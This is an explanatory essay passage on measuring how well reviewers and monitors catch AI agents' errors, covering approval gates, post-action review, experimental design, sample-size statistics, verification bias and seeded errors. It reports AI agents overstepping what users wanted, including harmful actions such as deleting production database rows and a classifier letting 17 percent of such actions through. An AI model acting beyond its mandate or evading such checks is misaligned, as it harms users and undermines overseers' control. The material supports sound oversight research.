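Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to slow people down, one of which was to have them make a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave correct advice 75 percent of the time.

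Some participants received the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. These three "cognitive forcing" designs were meant to interrupt quick, habitual acceptance. Another group had no AI. The figures below are for the task of picking out the ingredient.

| | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the wrong advice | Correct on all questions |
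|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Advice at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut reliance on wrong advice by a quarter, but when the advice was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve. A quarter of the advice was wrong, and the averages imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72 to 67 percent. As with the dog X-rays, people relied less on wrong advice but probably on correct advice too.

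Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment gives no reason to think that committing to an answer first protects people better than a 30-second wait.

Participants rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but these differences were not reliable. When the AI's advice was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction might choose one that lets more errors through.

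The researchers also split participants into halves by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The half who enjoy it more gained more from the forcing designs when the whole answer had to be right, but trusted and liked the designs less. The two halves gained about equally when only the ingredient had to be right.

### Letting someone else settle the disagreement

If people cling to their first answer when the AI disagrees, a second person could break the tie instead. This is the arrangement that Berger and colleagues found more accurate than AI advice, and they call it a hybrid confirmation tree. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

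- p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second term covers cases where the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first. The third term covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI. With p = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the result is about 0.83, slightly better than the AI alone. With p = 0.5, it drops to 0.65, and the firm would do better to let the AI decide.

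The result was similar for fake hotel reviews, which people spotted only 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. People who were told the AI's answer and its accuracy did about six percentage points better than the tree. The tiebreaker's skill also matters. Compared with taking AI advice, the weakest third of judges gained 17 points when one of the best judges broke the ties, but lost about a point when another weak judge did.

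The comparison with advice doesn't isolate the effect of order, because people answered before seeing the advice in some of the ten datasets and saw it with the case in others. The consistent difference is who resolves the conflict. When people disagreed with the advice, they rejected it 80 percent of the time when it was wrong and 66 percent of the time when it was right, which gives a d' of only about 0.4. Much of their high catch rate therefore came from rejecting advice they disagreed with, whether or not it was right. The tree also calls on a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases, so some of its advantage may come from the extra judgement. A fairer comparison would be with an arrangement that gave people advice and then added a second person.

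A second person doesn't always find more, though. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* summarises a 2008 trial by Gilbert and colleagues in which 28,204 women had their mammograms read both by one person with computer marks and by two people. Sensitivity was 87.2 percent with the computer and 87.7 percent with two people, and specificity was 96.9 and 97.4 percent. The second person helped mainly by sparing about 140 women a needless or doubtful recall.

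### Can someone reviewing an agent answer first?

All of these reviewers judged single cases and could answer from the same evidence as the AI, often in a couple of minutes. To judge the agent's morning of work independently, the mailbox owner would have to sort 120 messages, compare flights and prepare twelve payments. A programmer would have to write the code, and would then have no need for the agent's version. Several people in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they wouldn't work out an agent's answer for themselves in everyday life.

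Disagreement is also weaker evidence of an error when a task has many good solutions. When a radiologist and an AI disagree about whether a bone is broken, one of them is wrong, but if the agent books the 10:15 flight and the owner would have booked the 9:40, both choices may be fine. A tiebreaker would then be choosing between two acceptable trips, and a rule that treated every difference as a possible error would produce mostly false alarms.

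Some parts of an agent's work have one right answer that a person can find quickly, such as the printer's account number or the date of a meeting. Before approving a plan, a user could also write down which steps must not happen without a phone call. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forced thinking only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For example, the owner might judge first only when a payment goes to a changed account. No experiment covered here tested this on agents.

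The first judgement also has to be based on evidence the agent hasn't changed. By the time the agent asks to pay the printer, it has already replaced the printer's account number in the supplier list with the forger's. An owner who checks the list before opening the request will find the forger's number, and the request will match it.

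## What must an experiment hold constant to isolate the effect of timing?

If the mailbox owner looks up the printer's account before opening the payment request, only the order of two judgements changes, but moving a whole review to a later date changes much more. Hospitals have tried this with antibiotics, which a pharmacist can review soon after a doctor prescribes them or after a few days of treatment.

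*Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (Anderson, Watson and colleagues, 2019) compared early and late review in four hospitals in North Carolina. Two hospitals began with early review and two with late review, and each switched to the other after six months, with a one-month break in between. Pharmacists judged 20.4 percent of the antibiotics inappropriate at the early review and 41.0 percent at the late one, about 72 hours after the prescription.

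Better information could explain most of the gap between pharmacists' early and late reviews, so the gap doesn't show that they catch twice as many errors just by waiting. They had results from laboratory cultures, which identify the bacteria causing an infection, in 27.7 percent of early reviews and 52.8 percent of late ones. Make the extreme assumption that they never objected to a drug without a culture result, and objected equally often at both times when they had one. The additional results alone would then raise the share of reviews with an objection from 20.4 percent to about 39 percent.

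Pharmacists also telephoned the prescriber more often in late reviews (31.0 percent) than in early ones (10.9 percent). The meaning of "inappropriate" may have shifted too, because an antibiotic that works against many bacteria can be a sensible choice on the first day and needlessly broad once a culture has identified the cause.

The researchers also wanted pharmacists to approve each drug before the first dose, but the hospitals considered this infeasible, so patients could get one dose before the early review. In a survey, 25 of 80 clinicians said they had at least once chosen a different antibiotic to avoid the pharmacist. The reviews therefore affected which prescriptions doctors wrote as well as how pharmacists judged them. *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention* (Tamma, Avdic and colleagues, 2016) also compared approval beforehand with later review, in a quasi-experimental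 trial with 1,508 patients. A patient's file usually grows with each day in hospital, so any trial of this kind has to deal with the same difference in information.

### Timing, design or harm

An experimenter who asks whether late review is better than early review may want to know any of three things.

| Question | What differs between the groups | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does timing alone affect how many errors people catch? | Whether people judge an action before, during or after it | Actions, errors, information, time, reviewers and the way they answer |
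| Which review design catches more? | Everything that comes with each design | Tasks, agent and reviewers |
| Which review design prevents more harm? | Everything that comes with each design, including what the agent does after an objection | Tasks, agent, reviewers and the state of all files and accounts at the start |

Yan compared two whole designs, one with standing rules and one with approval of every action. A firm choosing between two products needs that kind of result, because it will get the whole product. But if one design does better, the firm can't tell from the result which part to keep. A designer could learn from an experiment on timing alone whether to move the review or to leave it in place and show people more.

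Researchers have to measure harm separately because catching an error doesn't always prevent harm. If the owner refuses a payment, the agent might correct the account number, give up, or send the money by another route. To count the harm, researchers have to let the agent carry on after a refusal.

### One experiment in detail

Suppose researchers want to know how timing alone affects the review of an office agent. They record 100 actions from an agent's morning of work in a simulated office and show every reviewer the same recording. The agent's behavior then can't differ between groups, as the clinicians' behavior did in the antibiotics trial. However, the experiment also can't measure a real benefit of some review designs, which is that they prevent the agent from making certain errors.

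The recording includes two messages that give a new bank account, one in the printer's name and one in the cleaners'. For half of the reviewers, the printer's message is forged and the cleaners' is genuine, and for the other half this is reversed. The forgery is a seeded error, meaning one the researchers planted. The genuine change is a fair test for false alarms because it looks much like the forgery. If all the correct actions were as harmless as filing a newsletter, the false-alarm rate would be low in every group and largely uninformative.

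The researchers assign people at random to three groups.

| | Approval gate | Passive monitoring | Post-action review |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the action | Waiting | Under way | Done |
| What the reviewer does | Approves or refuses it | Presses "stop" if it looks wrong | Marks it if it looks wrong |
| What an objection does | Blocks the action | Interrupts it | Reverses it |

For each action, all three groups see the same card, which shows the action, the message that led to it and the relevant earlier steps. Nobody sees anything that happened later. Everyone has 20 minutes for the 100 actions. Reviewers who object have to name the action and give a reason, and the time they spend doing this doesn't count towards the 20 minutes. The recording continues after an objection, because a reviewer who ended it at the thirtieth action would never see a forgery at the sixtieth.

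The forgery appears at a random point in the recording. In Anthropic's study, testers who had already answered many prompts caught fewer dangerous commands. If the forgery always came late for one group and early for another, a difference between the groups could be due to its position rather than to when people reviewed the work.

Giving every reviewer 20 minutes equalises total review time but not pace. At the gate, a reviewer can spend two seconds on a newsletter and a full minute on a payment. In passive monitoring, a new card appears every 12 seconds. The researchers could show every card for 12 seconds in all three groups, but that would remove one of the gate's main advantages, that the agent waits for the reviewer. The best option is to run both versions and see whether the result changes.

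The groups also differ in how people answer. People at the gate must make 100 decisions, while people who only watch may never press a button. A fourth group could review finished actions and mark each one "correct" or "wrong". If this group caught more errors than the people who marked only suspicious actions, the likely reason would be having to judge every action, since both groups would review at the same stage.

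### What the reviewers can't all see

When the information is the same, the gate and the fourth group, which also has to judge every action, differ only in whether the action has already happened and what an objection would do. One could argue that this comparison no longer has much to do with real reviews. People often review late because they will know more by then, and nobody would deliberately hide the hotel's confirmation from the owner.

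That is a good reason to run more than the narrow experiment, but its result would still be useful. If people with the same information caught equally many errors before and after an action, a firm could concentrate on giving reviewers at its gate better information.

Some information can't exist before the action, which makes the effect of timing hard to isolate. A factorial experiment deals with this by testing every combination of review timing and whether reviewers see a consequence. Those who review before the action would see an accurate preview of the consequence, much like the ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested. The catch rates below are invented.

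| | Record only | Record and consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 40% | 60% |
| After the action | 42% | 65% |

In this example, reviewing later adds 2 percentage points when people see only the record, while showing the consequence adds 20 points at the gate. A researcher who compared an ordinary gate with a late review of the results would find a 25-point difference and might attribute all of it to timing. Timing and seeing the consequence also interact in the table, since later review adds 5 points when people see the consequence but only 2 when they don't.

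Some consequences can't be previewed. For example, nobody can show the owner the printer's reminder before the printer has sent it. Researchers can measure the reminder's effect on people who review afterwards by showing it to half of them, but they can't estimate the effect it would have had on people who review beforehand.

### Skill, stakes and rare errors

The groups need to be equally skilled. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers caught far more silent defects than beginners. Suppose one group had 10 percent beginners and 30 percent advanced programmers, and another had the reverse. At the catch rates in that experiment, the first group would catch 42 percent and the second 34 percent, even if timing made no difference. Random assignment makes such an imbalance unlikely in groups of 500, but it could easily happen in groups of 20. Researchers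 can prevent it by sorting people by experience and then assigning them at random within each level.

They also have to give the reviewers something to lose, since they can't put anyone's savings at risk. A bonus that shrinks with every miss and every false alarm is the obvious substitute, but the ratio between the two deductions affects the result. In signal detection theory, the criterion that costs a reviewer least on average is

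- c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

where p is the prevalence of errors and ln is the natural logarithm. Take reviewers with a d' of 1.9 and one error per 100 actions. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the best c is about 1.2, and they would catch 40 percent of errors and wrongly stop 1.6 percent of correct actions. If a miss costs 50 times as much, the best c is about 0.36, and they would catch 72 percent and wrongly stop 9.5 percent. Real people won't hit these values exactly, but the example shows why every group needs the same payment scheme. The ratio should also resemble the one in the work the experiment is meant to represent.

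Money alone doesn't make the situation believable. If reviewers know they are watching a recording, they will see an action that is "waiting" as already done, and the three groups may effectively be doing the same task. An ethics committee might let the researchers say that the agent is live and explain the truth afterwards. At the end, the researchers should ask reviewers whether they believed they could still stop the action.

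The prevalence of errors enters the same formula, and rare errors are also harder to find for other reasons. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, six of every participant's seven trials contained an error. That suited its purpose of measuring how long people took to find and repair mistakes, but reviewers who expect an error almost every time can't show how people behave when 99 actions in 100 are correct. The researchers could run the office experiment with one forgery per 100 actions and again with ten, to see whether the best time for a review depends on how often the agent is wrong.

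### After someone notices the first error

Each reviewer could try all three arrangements (a within-person design) instead of only one (a between-person design). A within-person design compares people with themselves, so differences in skill between reviewers matter less.

The weakness of the within-person design is carry-over from one task to the next. Someone who has just found a forged invoice will look at the next invoice differently. Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs of this when people caught a larger share of silent defects directly after a visible failure than when a correct task came in between. If a gate followed a visible failure and the monitoring followed a correct task, the gate would look better than it is.

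The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which equal numbers of people go through the arrangements in each possible order, so that practice helps each arrangement equally. Zhou and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the three tasks, the order of the two checking schedules and the position of the errors.

Counterbalancing the order of the conditions removes carry-over from the comparison only if carry-over is equally strong in both directions. A reviewer at a gate has the changed account number right in front of them, and may learn from it what a forgery looks like and then recognise one in a moving log. Someone who watches the log first and misses the forgery learns nothing that would help at the gate. Coming second would then improve detection in monitoring but not at the gate.

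A break between the arrangements doesn't solve this either. The month between the two halves of the antibiotics trial may have let some habits fade, but the pharmacists kept their training and experience. Reviewers who discover that researchers plant errors will probably remember it for more than a month.

For these reasons, the main comparison in the office experiment should be between people and use only the first seeded error each person meets. The researchers can add later errors to study how alertness changes, as long as they report them separately. They should also wait until the end to tell anyone whether an objection was right, because earlier feedback would create another difference between people who object and people who don't.

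### False alarms without separate decisions

False alarms are easy to count at an approval gate, because every refusal of a correct action is a false alarm. In passive monitoring, a person watches for 20 minutes and presses a button now and then, so the researchers have to decide how many chances that person had to raise a false alarm.

Suppose people in the monitoring group catch 60 percent of the forgeries and, on average, interrupt twice for something harmless. Out of 99 correct actions, that is a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, which gives a d' of 2.3. The researchers could instead divide the recording into minutes. Nineteen of the 20 minutes contain no error, so two false alarms make a rate of about 11 percent, and d' drops to 1.5 even though the reviewers' behaviour is the same. A comparison that counted by action at the gate and by minute in monitoring would therefore make the gate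 look better merely because of the difference in counting.

Asking reviewers to name the action they object to lets the researchers count catches by action in every group. The researchers should also set a deadline for catches before they see any results, and it should be the moment the harm becomes irreversible. If the owner presses "stop" two minutes after the forged payment and points to the right line in the log, this is a catch, but it is timely only if the bank has not yet released the money.

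People also interrupt an agent to look more closely. If someone pauses a running agent, checks the account and lets it continue, the researchers shouldn't count the pause as a false alarm, just as they shouldn't if a reviewer at the gate phones the cleaners and then approves their payment. They can record the lost time separately.

### How many reviewers are enough?

With one seeded error per person, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

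- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 belongs to a 5 percent test, which accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Distinguishing that rate from 20 percent takes about 530 people per group, so the company's 1,053 testers would have been just about enough for two groups. Three groups would need about 1,600 people in total. Comparing every pair of groups also requires a stricter threshold for each test, because three tests give three chances of a false positive. At a significance threshold of 1.7 percent per test, each group needs about 710 people. Smaller differences require much larger groups, with about 3,400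 people in each to distinguish 13.6 percent from 16 percent.

It is tempting to show each person more errors instead. But someone who catches one forgery is more likely than average to catch the next, so ten judgements from one person contain less information than ten judgements from ten people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of judgements by

- 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of errors per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between one person's results. At ρ = 0 the judgements are independent. At ρ = 1, people catch either all of their errors or none, and the additional errors are worthless. The table gives the approximate number of people per group for the comparison of 13.6 with 20 percent.

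| Seeded errors per person | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 530 |
| 5 | 150 | 235 |
| 10 | 100 | 195 |
| 20 | 75 | 180 |

The first few additional errors per person greatly reduce the number of people needed, but the reduction from each further error soon shrinks if ρ is high. At ρ = 0.3, the group would need at least about 160 people, however many errors each person was given.

Researchers seldom know ρ in advance, but Dissanayake and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Of the 35 participants with usable results for both of their silent defects, 16 caught exactly one. If the catches had been independent, about 17 would have. This gives an estimate for ρ of roughly 0.05, though with so few people the true value could be as high as 0.4.

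More errors per person also make the experiment less realistic. At one forgery per 100 actions, a person must review 1,000 actions to see ten forgeries, which takes more than three hours at 12 seconds per action. The researchers can shorten the session only by making errors more common, which changes how people review. The same correlation helps a within-person design because it makes a person's results under two arrangements more alike. If the correlation ρ is 0.05, about 505 people who each try both arrangements can replace two groups of 530, but this design introduces carry-over from the first arrangement to the second.

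### Items that only some people see

Review designs differ in which actions they ask people about, so comparing only the answers people gave can be misleading. In Yan's experiment, for example, that comparison makes it look as if writing rules made people much more permissive. When the assistant asked for approval of an action that went beyond the task, people who judged every action approved 40.3 percent of the time (96 of 238), while people who had set standing rules approved 66.8 percent of the time (133 of 199).

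But the two groups didn't answer the same questions, because the rules had already settled 46 of the 245 cases and nobody was asked about those. In 31 of them, a "never" rule had blocked the action. The people who wrote those rules would probably have refused many of the requests, and their refusals are missing from the 66.8 percent. Yan therefore reports an association and doesn't claim that the rules caused the approvals.

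If people had refused all 46 actions with missing answers, the approval rate would be 133 out of 245, or 54 percent. If they had approved all 46, it would be 73 percent, and if they had followed their own rules, it would be 60 percent. Even the lowest figure is 14 points above the other group's 40.3 percent, so the missing answers can't explain the whole gap. Chance could still explain part of it, as could differences between the groups' members, because Yan didn't randomise the assignment of some of the people with rules.

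The antibiotics trial has a similar problem, because its early and late reviews covered somewhat different prescriptions. The early review left out prescriptions that doctors wrote in the evening or at the weekend, and the late review would not normally have included drugs that a doctor stopped on the first day.

An experiment avoids this bias if it counts every seeded error in every group, whether or not anyone asked the reviewer about it. If a standing rule lets the forged payment through, the experiment counts that as a miss for the design, even though no person made a mistake at that moment. The researchers can separately report how people answered the requests they saw, which helps explain the result but can't replace it.

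### When the groups do equally well

If the experiment finds no significant difference between gate and post-action review, the data may still be compatible with a large one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, found that their new display had no meaningful effect on accuracy, but their study was small. If two groups of reviewers each recognise 13 of 24 wrong answers, and the judgements are independent, the true difference in their recognition rates could plausibly be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction.

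To show that two designs are about equally good, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The data do so if the whole range of plausible differences lies inside the margin. To show only that a cheaper design isn't much worse, researchers use a non-inferiority test, which checks just one direction.

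Among the 94 people whom Yan assigned at random, the assistant completed 0.7 percentage points more of the required actions with standing rules than with model review, with a plausible range from 1.9 points fewer to 3.4 points more. The two would count as equivalent if the margin for equivalence were 5 points, but not if it were 2. Yan set no margin before collecting the data and so does not claim equivalence. This is the right decision, because anyone who picks the margin after seeing the range can choose one wide enough to show equivalence.

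The margin for treating two catch rates as equivalent should depend on the harm that missed errors cause. A five-point difference may be unimportant when the errors are misfiled newsletters, but a firm that receives 200 forged invoices a year would pay ten more of them at the lower rate. Showing equivalence also requires a large sample. If the true catch rate is 13.6 percent in both groups, an experiment needs about 800 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the rates are within 5 points of each other.

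### Replaying a run to see what changed

Counting the errors people catch doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had objected. In a real office, an owner either refuses a payment or approves it, so only one outcome occurs, but a simulation can run both.

In October 2026, *ReplayRCA* tested the supervision of agents that handle refunds, orders and emails for an imaginary online shop. The supervisors were five AI models, so the results don't show how people would do. A supervisor could replace one of the agent's actions per run. When it did, the software restored the shop to its exact state before that action, carried out the replacement, and let the same agent continue to the end. The software repeated this process five times because the agent doesn't always behave the same way.

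It also ran the agent five times from the same point with the agent's original action. This works like the placebo in a drug trial. An agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt without any help, and when the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps, 27.7 percent of the attempts succeeded. The effect of an intervention is therefore

- success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

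A change made in review can make an agent do worse. One model, looking back at a failed run, changed a refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five attempts, although it had succeeded in three of five with its own refund amount.

Each live supervisor watched 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | False alarms in succeeding runs | Gain in success rate, failing runs |
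|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points |

If every intervention in a failing run counted as a catch, all five supervisors would have catch rates of at least 95 percent. But their interventions raised the agents' success rate by less than half of that. GPT-6.1 Sol often stepped in early and made the agent read another document, but the agent could still make its mistake afterward.

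On average, false alarms in succeeding runs left the agents' success rate unchanged or raised it by less than a percentage point, because the agents usually finished the task anyway. Under the scoring rules, a supervisor loses 5 points for every interruption, whatever its effect, but the gains in the table don't include this penalty. GPT-6 Luna raised a false alarm in 32 percent of the succeeding runs, but it had about 17 chances to intervene in each run, so its false alarm rate per decision was only around 2 percent.

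*ReplayRCA* also had four of the five models examine the same 62 failed runs afterwards and propose one correction each. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better this way, gaining 45.2 points instead of 30.6. For the other three, the difference was small enough to be chance, but the plausible ranges extended to about 10 points or more in at least one direction. These results therefore don't establish that early and late review worked equally well.

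This comparison of live supervision with later review doesn't isolate timing, even though it uses the same models and runs. Later reviewers could see the whole run, knew it had failed, and could change any step. Live supervisors saw only what had happened so far and could intervene only before irreversible actions. The wider choice of steps probably explains little of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain, since 90 percent of its later corrections were at points where it could also have intervened live. Knowing that the run had failed may explain much more. The later review also included no successful runs, so it provides no false-alarm rate. A fairer test would include successful runs without telling the models which runs had failed.

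Researchers could use the same method with human reviewers by replaying the agent's work after each objection. They would need an environment that software can restore exactly, which excludes real banks and customers. They would also have to decide which runs to include. *ReplayRCA* kept only the 103 of 143 runs whose outcome was fairly stable, so its failures were ones from which the agent rarely recovered. In everyday work, an agent may correct many of its own mistakes, in which case a reviewer who interrupts at each one would prevent less harm than these results suggest.

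## What can records from systems in use show?

Researchers who plant errors know how many there were to catch, but a firm that uses an agent has only a log of what people approved and refused. The log doesn't show which refusals caught real errors and which were false alarms, or which approvals were correct and which missed an error.

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This could mean that they review carelessly, or that they review carefully and the agent is nearly always right. An earlier Anthropic post gave a rate of 93 percent, and the increase is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may be proposing fewer commands that deserve refusal.

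The log also omits every action that nobody was asked to approve. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. Records of interruptions have the same gaps, and a person who interrupts may have spotted an error or just changed their mind.

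### Serious harm in flagged sessions

A company can count harm instead of catches. Anthropic did this with Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, comparing manual approval with auto mode. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

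Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level the company tested.

These sessions involved real projects, unlike the controlled test with 1,053 testers. But auto mode was not yet the default, so users or their employers had chosen the mode. Anthropic advised users to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves, and anyone who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for work in which an agent can delete a production database. More harm could therefore have occurred in manual sessions because the work was riskier, even if people reviewed it well. On the other hand, auto mode lets Claude work for longer without stopping, so each auto-mode session may have contained more chances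 to do harm.

The percentages also depend on what the pipeline flagged. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones. By Anthropic's figures, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would then be harmful, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The ranking reverses if the pipeline flags automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so readers can't rule out such a reversal or calculate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

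If the model graded one mode more leniently, that alone would create a difference between the modes, and the company reports no comparison with human grades. "Manual approval" may also include commands that no person saw, because half of the users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval.

The result is still some evidence in favour of auto mode, and it agrees with the controlled test. Like that test, though, it compares two reviews at the same point, so it can't help a firm decide when to review.

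### Checking what people accepted

Studying flagged sessions creates a problem that medical researchers call verification bias, which arises when people check mainly the cases they already suspect. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

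| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

The biopsies found 55 cancers, and the scan had picked out 50 of them, so it seems to detect 91 percent. But among people with normal scans, 40 biopsies found 5 cancers, which suggests about 50 cancers among all 400. On that estimate, the scan detects about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 percent. The bias makes the scan look better at detecting cancer but worse on healthy people. It seems to give a normal result to only 58 percent of them, and the corrected figure is 91 percent.

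The correction assumes that the 40 people who had a biopsy despite a normal scan were typical of the 400. If they had the biopsy because of symptoms, the scans probably missed fewer than 50 cancers. A random audit of accepted actions is useful because it avoids this assumption.

Suppose the mailbox owner's agent proposes 5,000 actions in a quarter. The owner objects to 100, and 60 of those turn out to be errors. Complaints from suppliers and customers reveal 10 errors among the 4,900 accepted actions, so the owner seems to have caught 60 out of 70 errors, or 86 percent. The firm's accountant then checks a random tenth of the accepted actions, 490 in all, and finds 6 errors. That implies about 60 errors among all the accepted actions, so the catch rate is closer to 60 out of 120, or 50 percent. The owner also objected to 40 of the roughly 4,880 correct actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.8 percent.

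With only six errors to base the estimate on, any catch rate from about 31 to 73 percent is plausible. In the cancer example, finding 2 cancers instead of 5 among the 40 people with normal scans would raise the corrected detection rate from 57 to 77 percent. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100 percent because it found no missed cases. They calculate that one missed case would have lowered the rate to 70 percent.

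The accountant can make better use of the same effort by checking risky actions more often. If the accountant checks half of the payments and one in twenty of the other actions, each faulty payment found counts as two errors and each other error found counts as twenty. The estimate remains fair because the firm knows how likely each action was to be checked.

Auditors miss errors too. If the accountant noticed only 3 of the 6 errors, the owner's catch rate would appear to be 67 percent instead of 50. The accountant therefore needs better evidence than the owner had, such as a phone call to the printer.

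Even without an audit, the firm knows what share of objections was justified if it investigates every one. In the statistical journal *REVSTAT*, Alonzo gives an example in which 47 percent of positive test results were correct, both among all patients and among only those whose disease status doctors had verified. The firm can therefore know that 60 of the owner's 100 objections were right without knowing how many errors the owner missed.

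Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17 percent of them through. The company took these actions from sessions in which the employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for the classifier to recognise, the classifier misses more than 17 percent in practice.

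### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Two people who review the same work separately can estimate how many errors it contains, even if neither finds them all. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, explained the method with two proofreaders. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

- N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the owner finds 20 errors in a month's records and the accountant finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The accountant found 10 of the owner's 20, which suggests that the accountant finds about half of all errors. If 15 is half, the total is 30. Together they found 25 different errors, so they both missed about 5. The owner's catch rate is 20 out of 30, or 67 percent.

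Biologists use the same calculation to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated its use in checking software. In their simulation, the best version for deciding whether to inspect a program again was the statistician Douglas Chapman's correction for small numbers. This version gives an answer even when the two inspectors' lists have no error in common, a case where the simple formula divides by zero.

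Polya's formula assumes that the two readers notice errors independently, an assumption he called essential. Of 60 errors, 30 might be easy to find and 30 so well hidden that neither reviewer can find them. If each reviewer independently catches 80 percent of the easy ones, they find 24 each and have about 19 in common. The formula then gives a total of 30, which leaves out all the hidden errors.

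Anthropic's controlled test can be used to check the formula, because the true number of dangerous commands, 1,053, was known. With the testers as one reviewer and the classifier as the other, the formula gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978. That total is only 7 percent too low, but it implies that 35 commands were missed by both, about a third of the actual 110.

Two reviewers' lists aren't enough to detect this problem, because testing for independence requires knowing how many errors both missed. More reviewers help. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several such estimates with the actual number of defects in inspected documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a version that allows for some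 defects being harder to find.

The method also requires both reviewers to examine the same set of errors, which is a problem when they work at different times. If the owner refuses a forged payment request, it never appears in the month-end records, so the accountant can't find it. They would have no catches in common, however good they both were. To use the formula, the firm would have to show the accountant every original request, including the refused ones, but not the owner's decisions.

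### Artificial threats at the airport

Airports insert artificial threats for screeners to find, so they can measure how many are caught without estimating how many real ones there were. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

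*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million artificial threats, which the machines had added to the images of 2.9 percent of bags. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who found more of the artificial threats were also more likely to find the real ones. Overall, screeners found 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the artificial threats. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of such artificial threats to look unrealistic.

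Seeded errors that are too easy to spot make reviewers look better than they are. They also become easier to spot with repetition. The screeners' hit rate rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the pictures.

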